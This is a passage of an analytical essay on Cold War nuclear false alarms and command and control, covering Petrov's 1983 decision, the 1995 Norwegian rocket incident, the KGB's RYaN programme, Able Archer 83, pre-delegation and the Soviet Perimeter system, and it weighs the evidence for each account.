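He gave The Washington Post several reasons. His training had taught him to expect a massive attack, and "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He knew that the system had flaws and considered it "raw" because it had been rushed into service. The ground radars also showed no missiles. He admitted that he had partly guessed. Although Soviet leaders were unusually afraid of an American attack that autumn, he thought a surprise attack was unlikely.

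These reasons are not equally good. The radars gave at most about 15 minutes' warning, so missiles on a 30-minute flight would have stayed below their horizon for roughly another ten minutes. The empty radar screens were therefore no evidence of a false alarm, because they would have been just as empty at that point in a real attack. The system's poor record was better evidence. The small number of missiles was good evidence too, but the number of apparent launches depended on the weather over Montana. In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden thinks that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of them, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles.

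Petrov's superiors praised him at first, but investigators later questioned him hard. They asked why he had not written everything down during the alarm, and he replied that he did not have a third hand. He believed they wanted a scapegoat for faulty equipment. He was neither punished nor rewarded. A high-level commission reported to the defence minister and is said to have found that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Programmers rewrote the software. The minister also had a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer, according to a semi-official history cited in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983?* (Podvig, 2022).

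### Which parts of the story have independent support?

Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces, made the 1983 alarm public in 1993. His account supports the outline of the story, but much of the detail comes from Petrov alone.

| Part of the story | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The satellites raised a serious false alarm in 1983 | Votintsev; the semi-official history, which dates it to July, perhaps by mistake |
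| A commission blamed software and lighting | Votintsev |
| The system reported five launches, and Petrov decided within five minutes | Petrov |
| An alert reached the General Staff automatically | Petrov; Podvig finds this consistent with how the system worked |
| Petrov's reasons for rejecting the alarm | Petrov |
| The response of the General Staff and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov | No known account |

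Accounts of the 1983 alarm differ in their details. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* describes Petrov as "drenched in sweat", but he told the Sun Journal that he "was not sweating". *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research institute PIR Center, identifies a more important inconsistency. In some interviews, Petrov said that the operators watching the satellite's picture had helped him decide, but in others he said that he had been forbidden to use their information. Writers have also introduced discrepancies. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors, whereas Petrov told Hoffman that it had already gone to them.

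Podvig sees no reason to doubt Petrov's account. PIR Center is much more hostile to it, relying on Vasily Lata, a retired general. Lata said that Oko was still being tested in 1983 and was not yet part of the system for deciding on retaliation, which would have made the alarm almost harmless. But the armed forces had formally accepted Oko the year before, and the alert apparently went to the General Staff. Lata also said that the officers on duty had no experience of the new system, although Petrov had worked on it for years. PIR Center also claims that the army discharged Petrov for talking about the alarm without permission, but it cites no document.

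### Did Petrov prevent a war?

Petrov's decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war", according to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, a profile by an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks. For this to be true, the people above him would have had to believe the alarm if he had not rejected it, and then to launch missiles because of it. Podvig describes the steps that Soviet procedure required:

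1. Serpukhov-15 sent its information to the command post of the early-warning army, which also controlled the radars.
2. That post added its own assessment and reported to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces.
3. The Air Defence Forces informed the command centre of the General Staff. Its duty officer would contact the political and military leadership, probably including the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
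4. If they agreed, they could issue a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command opened the links that would transmit one.
5. The General Staff then waited for proof of an attack, which would normally be nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. Only after that could the leaders order a launch, and they were free to decide against it.

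On this account, a mistaken report from Petrov could have led to a preliminary command at most. That command would have removed an important safeguard at a tense time, but it would not have launched anything.

Soviet officials had considered launch on warning around the end of the 1960s and rejected it. The Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders like the American ones in Greenland and England, so it would detect incoming missiles late. Satellites detected launches sooner, but that would give leaders no extra time if they insisted on radar confirmation. Submarine-launched missiles from the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in 17 to 22 minutes, and the Oko satellites could not detect their launch. Soviet planners relied instead on enough weapons surviving an attack to retaliate. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would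 survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but even then its leaders would have waited for the first explosions.

Podvig concludes that "nobody would have launched anything" because of a satellite alarm, but the evidence does not justify quite so much certainty. His account of the launch procedure relies heavily on a book by Valery Yarynich, a veteran of the Soviet missile forces, and he acknowledges that the equipment would have allowed leaders to launch on warning if they had accepted the risk. Blair, as noted earlier, judges that launch on warning did become central to Soviet plans. Podvig (1994) took a similar view in *The Operational Status of the Russian Space-Based Early Warning System*, calling warning satellites vital to a launch-on-warning capability on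 which both countries' deterrence partly rested. His later view is more credible because it draws on much more research into Soviet decisions, but nobody has published the orders in force in 1983.

Two earlier false alarms help show what might have happened without Petrov. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Soviet far east ran training data through the live computer while demonstrating his equipment to a senior party official. He had not told his superiors, and an alarm of a Chinese missile attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, the warning system treated the path of an American missile, which operators used for calibration, as a real attack. Neither alarm started the retaliation procedure.

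These cases suggest that higher headquarters would also have rejected the 1983 alarm, though neither happened during such a tense period. However, when a technical fault in the mid-1970s sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, one put its unit on alert. The others recognised the mistake.

Petrov probably did not prevent a war, because a war would have required several other people to make the same mistake and the leaders to abandon their own procedure. He still deserves credit for contradicting a computer whose designers took pride in leaving the assessment to machines, when he could not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the launches.

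### The Norwegian rocket of 25 January 1995

At 06:24 GMT on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from Andøya, an island in northern Norway, to study the northern lights. The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII about 21 metres long, larger than any of the more than 600 research rockets the range had fired before. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres, heading towards the North Pole, and came down in the sea near Spitsbergen. A Russian warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula, detected the rocket in flight. According to Forden, the radar technicians thought its flight looked like that of an American Trident missile sent to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere.

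Norway had announced the launch. On 21 December its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo that a Black Brant XII and two smaller rockets would fly between 15 January and 10 February, on days that depended on scientific conditions. Higgins, in *How Boris saved the Kremlin*, reported that Norway also notified airlines and air traffic controllers, and on the day of the launch broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies. Podvig thinks that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, never received the notice. Alternatively, officials may have received it but not noticed that this rocket would be much bigger than the earlier ones.

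It is unclear how far the alarm went. That afternoon the Russian news agency Interfax reported that Russian defences had shot down the rocket. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story within about an hour. The next day Yeltsin said he had used his command case, the Cheget, for the first time. The case connects the president with the military leadership and can transmit the preliminary command. It was still under development in 1983.

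Forden accepts Yeltsin's statement and believes that Russia was briefly ready to launch an all-out nuclear strike on the United States. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used the nuclear briefcase during the alarm. No knowledgeable source without a stake in the story has confirmed that he did, and there is some evidence that officers demonstrated the briefcase to him the day after the rocket launch. That evidence is also thin, since it comes from a private message Blair sent to Podvig in 2014.

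Yeltsin had reason to exaggerate. The Russian army was struggling in Chechnya, and he used the rocket incident to answer newspapers that called the army weak. He boasted that the military had known in less than a minute where the rocket came from and where it would land. If that was true, he had little reason to hold an emergency conference. Some Western military observers in Moscow told Higgins that Yeltsin might have invented the story to keep the West uncertain.

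Forden's own reasoning also counts against the idea that Russia was about to attack. In January 1995 the Oko satellites still watched the American missile fields around the clock. He argues that even if a radar had mistaken the rocket for a single missile, Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was following it. If the leaders conferred, procedure allowed them at most to issue the preliminary command, and there is no sign in any account that they issued it.

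According to Podvig (2005), in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch*, the Russian military maintained that the system had worked as intended and stopped the alarm at the right time. This is a fair defence of the command chain, but it does not explain why a rocket that Norway had announced a month earlier surprised the operators.

### Would better satellites make Russia safer?

After 1995 Russia lost much of its satellite coverage, and analysts disagreed about whether other countries should help restore it. In a 2001 Cato Institute study, Forden examined four false alarms, two American, one Soviet and one Russian. He argued that satellites had reassured leaders in three of them and had caused only the 1983 alarm. He therefore wanted the United States to help Russia repair its own system, since Russian leaders might not believe American data.

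*If It's Broke, Don't Fix It*, an article from Stanford University's CISAC research centre, argues that repairing Russia's early-warning system would make an accidental launch more likely. In its account, early warning played only a marginal part in Russian decisions, so its failures could do little harm, but commanders with a better system might be more willing to act on its alarms. The disagreement depends on whether Russia plans to launch on warning. Accurate satellites can prevent a disaster if it does, but if it waits for explosions, they add less safety and might encourage it to launch on warning instead.

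Russia's stated policy has since moved towards launch on warning. Its 2020 nuclear doctrine reserved the right to use nuclear weapons after "reliable data" showed ballistic missiles attacking Russia or its allies. The 2024 version extended this to massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain, and that the basic procedure has probably not changed.

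Meanwhile, the satellites have deteriorated. According to The Space Report, the last Oko satellites in highly elliptical orbits stopped working in January 2015. According to headlines in the *Blog archive* of Podvig's website, four successors were working in January 2024 and about three in March 2025. In January 2026, according to another headline, the satellites "may not be dead yet". If a radar mistook a research rocket for a missile today, Russian leaders might have much less evidence than in 1995 that no larger attack was coming.

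## Did computer-aided intelligence feed the Soviet fear of attack in 1983?

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, probably made the country's leaders more afraid of an American attack by ordering officers abroad to report signs of one. There is less evidence that the KGB's computer model had this effect. The orders were part of Operation RYaN, which began in 1981 and took its name from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". RYaN sought strategic warning, which comes before any missile is launched. In November 1983 a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, rehearsed the steps leading to a nuclear launch, and some Soviet forces went on alert. Historians disagree about whether Soviet leaders thought the exercise might hide a real attack.

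### Looking for an attack before the launch

The fullest American account is the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990). The board read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. It estimated that by 1983 new satellites gave Soviet leaders about 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack. But NATO was about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which by Soviet calculations would probably leave about 8 minutes' warning of a strike on Moscow. The missile's official range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach the city, but sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put it at 2,500.

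Detecting NATO's decision to attack would give the Soviet Union far more warning than detecting the launch. In February 1983, KGB headquarters told its stations in NATO countries that seven to ten days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision and the strike. Andropov had set the task of detecting preparations for an attack two years earlier, when he was still head of the KGB. In secret speeches that the National Security Archive (2018) published from Ukrainian files, he told officers "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war".

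### What officers abroad had to report

The February 1983 directive set 20 tasks. Officers had to find out where government leaders would go in a war, locate shelters, check the stocks of blood banks and follow the activities of church leaders. They also had to track movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings, and the London station had to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles describes a later list that included unusually full car parks in Washington and officials abruptly leaving dinners at the same time.

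The list eventually grew to 292 indicators. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer published translated files on RYaN from the Stasi, the East German security ministry, in *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Its introduction dates a catalogue of all 292 indicators to 1984 or 1985, but Miles writes that the intelligence services did not settle the final list until 1986.

Some of the indicators, such as activity at missile depots, could have revealed preparations for an attack, but many others also occur in peacetime. If each of the 292 indicators had a 1 percent chance of appearing on any given day for a harmless reason, independently of the others, about three would appear on an average day, and a day with none would come about once in 19 days. An analyst would need to know the normal rate of each indicator before treating a rise as a warning.

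KGB stations usually left out their specific sources, so Moscow could not easily tell a secret from a news item. Two stations that read the same newspaper could have seemed to confirm each other. In March 1984 the London station sent Moscow a report on a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in England. The story came from a British newspaper, but the station sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". Headquarters praised the same station for reporting a local campaign for blood donors, which matched an item on the list of warning signs.

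None of the London officers who worked on RYaN's political reporting believed an attack was near. Two of them told the station head that Moscow was mistaken, and that their own alarmist reports might be partly to blame. They kept sending such reports because headquarters demanded them. The board described a "self-reinforcing cycle", in which worried leaders asked for more reports and the reports worried them further.

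Headquarters required stations to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. But the London station often failed to do so, which deprived Moscow of some of the evidence that could have reassured it.

Much of this account comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He could see what the KGB's London station sent and how headquarters replied, but he was less well placed to know how the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, interpreted the reports. The Greenham Common and blood-donor reports also date from after Able Archer, so they are better evidence of how the cycle worked than of how strong it was in November 1983.

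### How the computer scored the two countries

The board reported that the KGB developed its computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The KGB had told the Politburo that the balance between the superpowers had become too complex to assess without one. The model drew on 40,000 weighted items of data. About 200 employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret statistics on the budget, labour, natural resources and currency reserves. The board did not have the list of items, but understood that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War.

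The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it.

| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The board's report mentions a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the score falling below that line. Censors blacked out the source, so outsiders cannot judge its reliability. The board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans, or that the Politburo had made any contingency plans based on its results.

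The score was a ratio, so it could fall even if Soviet power did not decline and the United States made no hostile decision. If Soviet power had stayed the same while American power grew by 12.5 percent, a score of 45 would have dropped to 40. The model could measure Soviet weakness relative to the United States, but not whether the United States meant to exploit it. KGB analysts started by assuming that decisive American superiority might tempt Washington to attack.

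That assumption conflicts with Wohlstetter's view that second-strike capability is what deters an attack. American analysts later ran simulations that approximated the Soviet model and calculated that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. This would have alarmed a planner who wanted to win a war, but about 1,500 warheads would still have been a formidable second strike.

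Miles disputes that RYaN could have warned anyone in 1983. He found that Warsaw Pact files describe it as a research project on using computers in intelligence. A month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the Stasi that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". In August 1984, KGB experts were explaining a new system for detecting war preparations to their East German colleagues, according to a Stasi (1984) note.

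Part of this disagreement arises because writers use one name for several activities: comparing national strength, collecting signs of attack abroad, and building a computer system to evaluate those signs. Miles's evidence about the computer system is strong, but it does not rule out that an older program was already producing scores of national strength. The CIA's *A Cold War Conundrum* (1997) describes the KGB using such a program in early 1981. Officers abroad were also reporting before the new system was ready, and Kryuchkov mentioned in the same conversation with the Stasi that some of them had to report every two weeks.

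### Able Archer 83

NATO held Able Archer every year to practise the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In the 1983 scenario, Warsaw Pact forces invaded Western Europe and used chemical weapons, and NATO eventually responded with nuclear strikes. The exercise ran from 7 to 11 November and consisted mainly of messages between headquarters.

The exercise had several new features. NATO tested new release procedures and used messages to move imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, whereas earlier exercises had kept them at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads to practise nuclear weapons handling. Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015), in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, add that the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence during the larger series of exercises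 that autumn.

Soviet forces had watched earlier exercises, but the board called their military reaction to this one "unparalleled in scale". Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions. From 4 to 10 November the air force suspended other flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them, and some forces stayed at 30 minutes' readiness around the clock.

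Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert. He recommended that American forces not raise theirs. If they had, Soviet officers could have seen real preparations during an exercise they already distrusted. Perroots did not know that the Soviets feared an attack, and the board called his choice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". He later became convinced that the danger had been serious, and a letter he wrote before retiring in 1989 led the board to investigate.

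### How afraid were Soviet leaders?

American intelligence agencies concluded in May 1984, and again that August, that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was propaganda meant to discredit American policy. The agencies noted that only selected air units had gone on alert, whereas a government expecting an attack would have prepared all its forces. According to a CIA article on the scare, they also distrusted the reports of Soviet fear because these were fragmentary and came mostly from the British, who would not identify Gordievsky as their source.

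William Casey, the CIA's director, sent President Reagan a different assessment in June. It described unusual Soviet measures over a longer period, such as keeping military trucks out of the harvest and converting tractor factories to make tanks. Casey argued that these were too costly to be bluster. Reagan called the events "really scary". Costly measures are better evidence than speeches, but these could have been preparations for a long arms race rather than for an attack that month.

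The board thought the 1984 estimates were far too certain. It pointed out that analysts had admitted in the May estimate that they had been unable to examine in detail how Moscow assessed recent NATO exercises. It wanted analysts to judge both how likely each explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. By that test, even a one-in-five chance that the Soviet fear was real would have justified more careful exercises.

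The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, but found it hard to gauge how much. It had no original Soviet records or interviews with Soviet officials to work from, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). Documents published since then support some claims better than others.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt |
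|---|---|---|
| Soviet leaders feared an eventual American first strike | Andropov's 1981 speeches and the February 1983 directive | In July 1981 Andropov told the Stasi's chief that Washington was "not willing to start a war" |
| Soviet forces raised their alert during Able Archer | American intelligence records and later testimony by Viktor Yesin, a missile forces general | Officers told missile crews that the danger was higher because of the 7 November holiday |
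| Leaders thought the exercise might hide an attack | Gordievsky's account of an urgent KGB telegram, and a warning by Defence Minister Ustinov | Nobody has found the telegram, and East German reports treated Able Archer as an exercise |
| Moscow came close to launching | No known document | The National Security Archive also finds no evidence of an imminent launch |

Ustinov wrote in *Pravda* on 19 November that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from real deployments for an attack. He had an obvious propaganda motive, but a confidential journal of the Soviet General Staff repeated the warning in February 1984. The journal is better evidence because its readers were Soviet officers, although it assessed the exercises after they had ended.

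Miles points out that the Politburo discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise. The National Security Archive replies that Andropov was ill and governed from his hospital bed, so the minutes would not record the main discussions. But his bodyguards recalled no emergency visits, and the Politburo had held an emergency meeting without him in September, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Both facts make a secret crisis among the top leaders less likely.

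The timing of the alert is less clear. Miles writes that it ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to the use of nuclear weapons, which would be strange for a government expecting a real strike. The board found only that the alert had evidently ended by 11 November, and it dated the suspension of flights to the 10th. If the board's dates are right, some precautions continued into the nuclear phase.

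Yesin's account can reconcile much of the evidence. He said his forces went on combat alert and received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. They knew it was an exercise, but "couldn't fully eliminate the chance" of a strike. Soviet commanders could therefore take precautions without expecting an attack, as American officers did in June 1980.

### What did the model change?

The computer model probably quantified a fear that Soviet leaders already held. By late 1980 the Communist Party had told its intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack. The leaders had lived through Germany's surprise invasion in 1941, and they were watching the United States develop more accurate missiles. They also knew, without the model, that their economy was falling behind.

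The timing also suggests that the score did not drive Soviet leaders' fear. The lowest score the board reported, 45, dates from 1984. Yet RYaN was becoming less urgent by the middle of that year, and by early 1985 the KGB no longer took the threat of a surprise attack seriously. If leaders had relied on the score, their fear should have grown as it approached 40. The board offered other explanations for the change, including that the expected attack had not come and that the leaders who most distrusted Washington were gone. No published source gives the score for November 1983.

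The model may still have influenced the KGB itself. In 1988 American analysts thought the model's results might have added to the sense of urgency at headquarters. The board suspected that a numerical score would impress Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers. A threshold could also make a slow decline look like an approaching deadline. But others were sceptical of such systems. In 1985 Vadim Zagladin, a senior party official, wrote that American computers often mistook geese for missiles and that Soviet ones deserved no more trust.

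The demand for reports brought headquarters a steady supply of apparent evidence, and this effect is better documented than the model's. The model's effect on the Politburo remains uncertain. The KGB reportedly sent the Politburo the model's results every month, but no published record shows how the members responded, and the KGB's archives are largely closed.

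## Can retaliation be made certain without making accidents likelier?

No known system makes retaliation certain without adding some risk of accident. A government can let more people, links and machines pass on a launch order, but any of them could also pass on a mistaken or unauthorised one. Locks and codes reduce that danger, but they can also block a legitimate order. Both superpowers feared decapitation, so they tried to make retaliation more certain. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to launch missiles even after an attack had killed its leaders.

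### Always and never

Political leaders want nuclear weapons always to fire when they give the order, even after a surprise attack, and never to fire otherwise. Strategists call this the always/never dilemma. Measures that serve the first aim provide positive control, and those that serve the second provide negative control. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), add a third aim, stricter civilian control than other weapons need. This aim can conflict with the first, because a rule that only the president may order a launch would prevent retaliation if the president were dead.

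An example with invented numbers shows the conflict. Suppose a launch order can travel over any of five links, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one link survives is 97 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single link. But if each link has a 0.1 percent chance per year of carrying a false order, having five links raises the yearly risk of a false order to about 0.5 percent.

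Now suppose engineers lock the weapons with a code held at one headquarters, which has a 70 percent chance of surviving. A false order without the code can no longer fire anything, but the chance that a real order works falls from 97 to 68 percent. Copying the code to other headquarters would recover some of that loss, but would give more people access to the code.

### Authority given in advance

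President Truman kept the decision to use atomic weapons for himself and left the weapons with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. He did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one. *The Three-Body Problem* (Edelman, 2026) traces how fear of a Soviet surprise attack loosened these rules. In 1955 Killian's committee recommended nuclear warheads for air defence, which would require "instant use" once officers had confirmed a hostile act. That June an exercise called Operation Alert exposed serious delays in communication among senior officials.

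By the end of 1956, President Eisenhower had given five senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons for air defence. A second order allowed commanders to retaliate if a Soviet attack made it impossible to reach the president. Officials took about three years to settle its terms because they worried about escalation and how allies would react.

This practice is called pre-delegation. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven commanders held such authority at some time between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. In 1968 the advance instructions still called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, so they could have led to a nuclear strike on a country that had not attacked. President Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would allow a response against only one of them, and a non-nuclear response to a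 conventional attack.

Pre-delegation is cheap, and it reduces what an enemy could gain by killing the president. It also lets the president set narrow conditions and take back control if communications return. One alternative is to follow the constitutional line of succession, but authority might then pass to a cabinet member who knew little about nuclear plans. Another is to pass authority automatically to the highest-ranking survivor, but as communication links broke and were restored, several people could each believe they were in charge.

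The main objection is that a commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order, and so could make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone below. The limits of the authority can also become unclear. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, the long-time head of the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. That would have been pre-emption, which goes well beyond retaliating on behalf of a president who could not be reached.

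The United States reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of this authority in 1976. Blair (1993) wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that versions of it lasted until at least the mid-1980s. The public record does not show whether any remain.

### Locks and flying command posts

Coded locks can conflict with pre-delegation. A permissive action link, the American version, prevents someone who has a weapon from using it without a code. If only the president could supply the code, a commander with delegated authority could not use the weapons after the president's death. Blair reported that, contrary to common belief, the American and Russian militaries both had custody of all the codes needed to order an all-out attack. If so, the codes could stop a rogue crew from launching but would not prevent a rogue high command from ordering an attack.

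The Soviet command system had an extra safeguard that made it hard for one leader to start a nuclear war alone. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2004 book that Podvig edited, the system could not issue a launch order without a "missile attack" signal from the warning system. For a first strike, the leader and the defence minister would have had to tell the central command post to create the signal by hand.

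*Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019) describes a similar rule for Russia's three nuclear briefcases, which belong to the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Permission to launch requires codes from at least two of them. This protects against one reckless person, but killing any two of the three would block retaliation unless there is some other way to give the order.

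Flying command posts offer some protection without handing the decision to more people. An aircraft in the air is much harder to hit than a known bunker, and it can carry a surviving leader or pass on an order. The American E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, can take off within minutes from bases chosen at random. The navy's E-6B relays orders to submarines, and its crew can launch land-based missiles if their control centres fail. Orders can also travel over hardened satellites and ground links.

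Edelman, a former Pentagon policy chief, wants the United States to replace these ageing aircraft on schedule. He argues that decapitation is the only plausible way to win a nuclear war, and that Chinese and Russian anti-satellite weapons have revived the threat. He acknowledges that possessing these weapons does not prove that either country intends such an attack. For crisis stability, the aircraft have an advantage over pre-delegation because they make retaliation more certain while leaving the decision with political leaders, provided one survives.

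### When alerts answer alerts

In peacetime, a government can favour "never", but in a crisis it may relax its safeguards to keep its weapons usable. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* warns that some states may change their command arrangements in this way as a crisis develops. *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (Arceneaux, 2023) argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis raises the risk of unintended escalation, even if neither side crosses the other's red line.

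In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), the American political scientist Paul Bracken argued that the superpowers' warning and alert systems had become linked. Each side could detect the other's precautions, and its procedures called for precautions in reply. An alert on one side could therefore lead to a higher alert on the other, and so on, even if neither government wanted war, much as mobilisation orders had prompted further mobilisation in 1914.

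In *Crisis Stability in Soviet-American Strategic Relations*, written in the late 1980s, Hermann pointed out that a crisis can also show leaders weaknesses in their own forces that they had not known about. Leaders may then doubt that they could retaliate, just when war seems most likely.

Bracken's spiral would keep growing only if each side responded to the other's steps with larger ones, as in Schelling's model of mutual adjustment. Leaders and commanders have usually shown more restraint, as Perroots did during Able Archer, partly by luck. Hermann noted that superpower confrontations had recently stayed limited mainly because the side that felt provoked chose not to escalate, but he doubted that such restraint would last if vital interests were at stake. The links Bracken described were real, but no crisis has shown how far they could lead two governments to escalate.

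Blair argued in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that weak command systems gave both superpowers a reason to fire early. Both claimed they could absorb an attack and then retaliate, but they doubted that their command systems would keep working long enough to do so. Their military planners therefore prepared to launch while the systems were still intact.

In the earlier calculation about launch on warning, leaders had to be 90 percent sure of an attack before launching if a mistaken war was nine times as bad as losing the land-based missiles. If waiting could also leave them unable to order any retaliation, and that made the loss three times as great, the required certainty would fall to 75 percent. Fragile command can thus make leaders willing to launch on a more doubtful alarm, even if many of their missiles are safe at sea.

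By the same calculation, one possible remedy is to reduce what a country loses by waiting. Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, proposed a delayed-response option so that a president would not have to launch while under attack. Perimeter was a Soviet attempt to solve the same problem.

### How Perimeter works

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. Blair later learned from Russian designers and operators that this was a test of Perimeter, and American officials confirmed key details. The General Staff sent a message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. Once in flight and within radio range, the rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 ICBM in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

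Published accounts, including Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers* (RAND, 2016), agree on the broad sequence:

1. In a crisis, the supreme commander, who is now the Russian president, authorises retaliation in advance in case the leadership is lost. In Blair's account, the General Staff then activates a radio bunker by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Sensors watch for nuclear explosions on national territory. They measure light, radioactivity, shocks in the ground and air pressure.
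3. Other equipment checks whether the links to the leadership still work.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, the people in a surviving command centre can order a launch with their own codes.
5. A radio transmitter sends the order to command rockets, which may be hundreds of miles away. These rockets carry transmitters in place of warheads.
6. The command rockets take off and broadcast the order and the codes for 20 to 50 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
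7. Missiles in silos can launch automatically, even if their crews are dead. Submarines and bombers can probably receive the order too.

It is less clear how much people decide at the fourth step. In 1993 Blair described a small team that only carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while machines did the rest. According to Barrett, an operator in a bunker makes the final decision. The chapter in Podvig's book also says that people give the order, but it describes an earlier plan that would have left them out. Once leaders had activated the system, the command rockets would have launched automatically unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The designers seem to have abandoned this plan because the countdown might have been impossible to stop.

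The evidence that Perimeter automates the delivery of an order is therefore stronger than the evidence that it automates the decision to give one. The 1984 test is good evidence that the relay worked, but it shows little about who would decide in a real war, because the General Staff started the exercise on purpose.

The accounts also share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Podvig's book relies heavily on Blair and Yarynich for its description of Russian command, and Barrett draws on all three. Blair later became more cautious. In 1993 he wrote that Russia kept the system on constant combat alert, but Barrett cites Blair's 1995 book for the view that Russia had only partly deployed it.

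Official information is scarce. Ryabikhin writes that the Russian defence ministry's website dates the system's introduction to 1986, and that the commander of the rocket forces confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty. Ryabikhin also mentions unconfirmed reports that its central component uses artificial intelligence software, but gives no details. The Moscow Times (2020) reports that President Putin urged officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, however modern they already were.

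### Does Perimeter make leaders more willing to wait?

The case for Perimeter is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they are killed can wait when they doubt an alarm. In the earlier calculation, if the system cut the loss from waiting by two-thirds, leaders would need to be 96 percent certain of an attack before launching, up from 90 percent. Barrett cites Blair's 1995 view that such a system could be less dangerous than launch on warning.

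Perimeter also requires stronger evidence than a warning satellite can give. Sunlight on clouds can look like a missile launch, but it cannot cause the ground shaking and loss of contact with the General Staff that Perimeter checks for. In Barrett's analysis, a false alarm could cause a launch only if there were a crisis, the system had been activated, a nuclear explosion appeared to have occurred, communications were lost and an operator let the launch proceed.

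A meteorite could be mistaken for the explosion. Barrett reports that about eight asteroids a year explode with the energy of at least one kiloton. If they fall evenly over the globe, one would explode within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. The asteroid would also have to explode during a crisis, at about the same time as a communications failure.

A real nuclear explosion with a misunderstood cause is more worrying. A bomb planted by terrorists, or a strike by a third country, could set off the sensors and cut the links at the same time, so the two checks are not independent in that case. In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists explode a bomb near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later. The operator in the bunker feels the second blast but does not know about the first. The operator might have an hour to decide, far longer than Petrov had, but would receive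 no new information.

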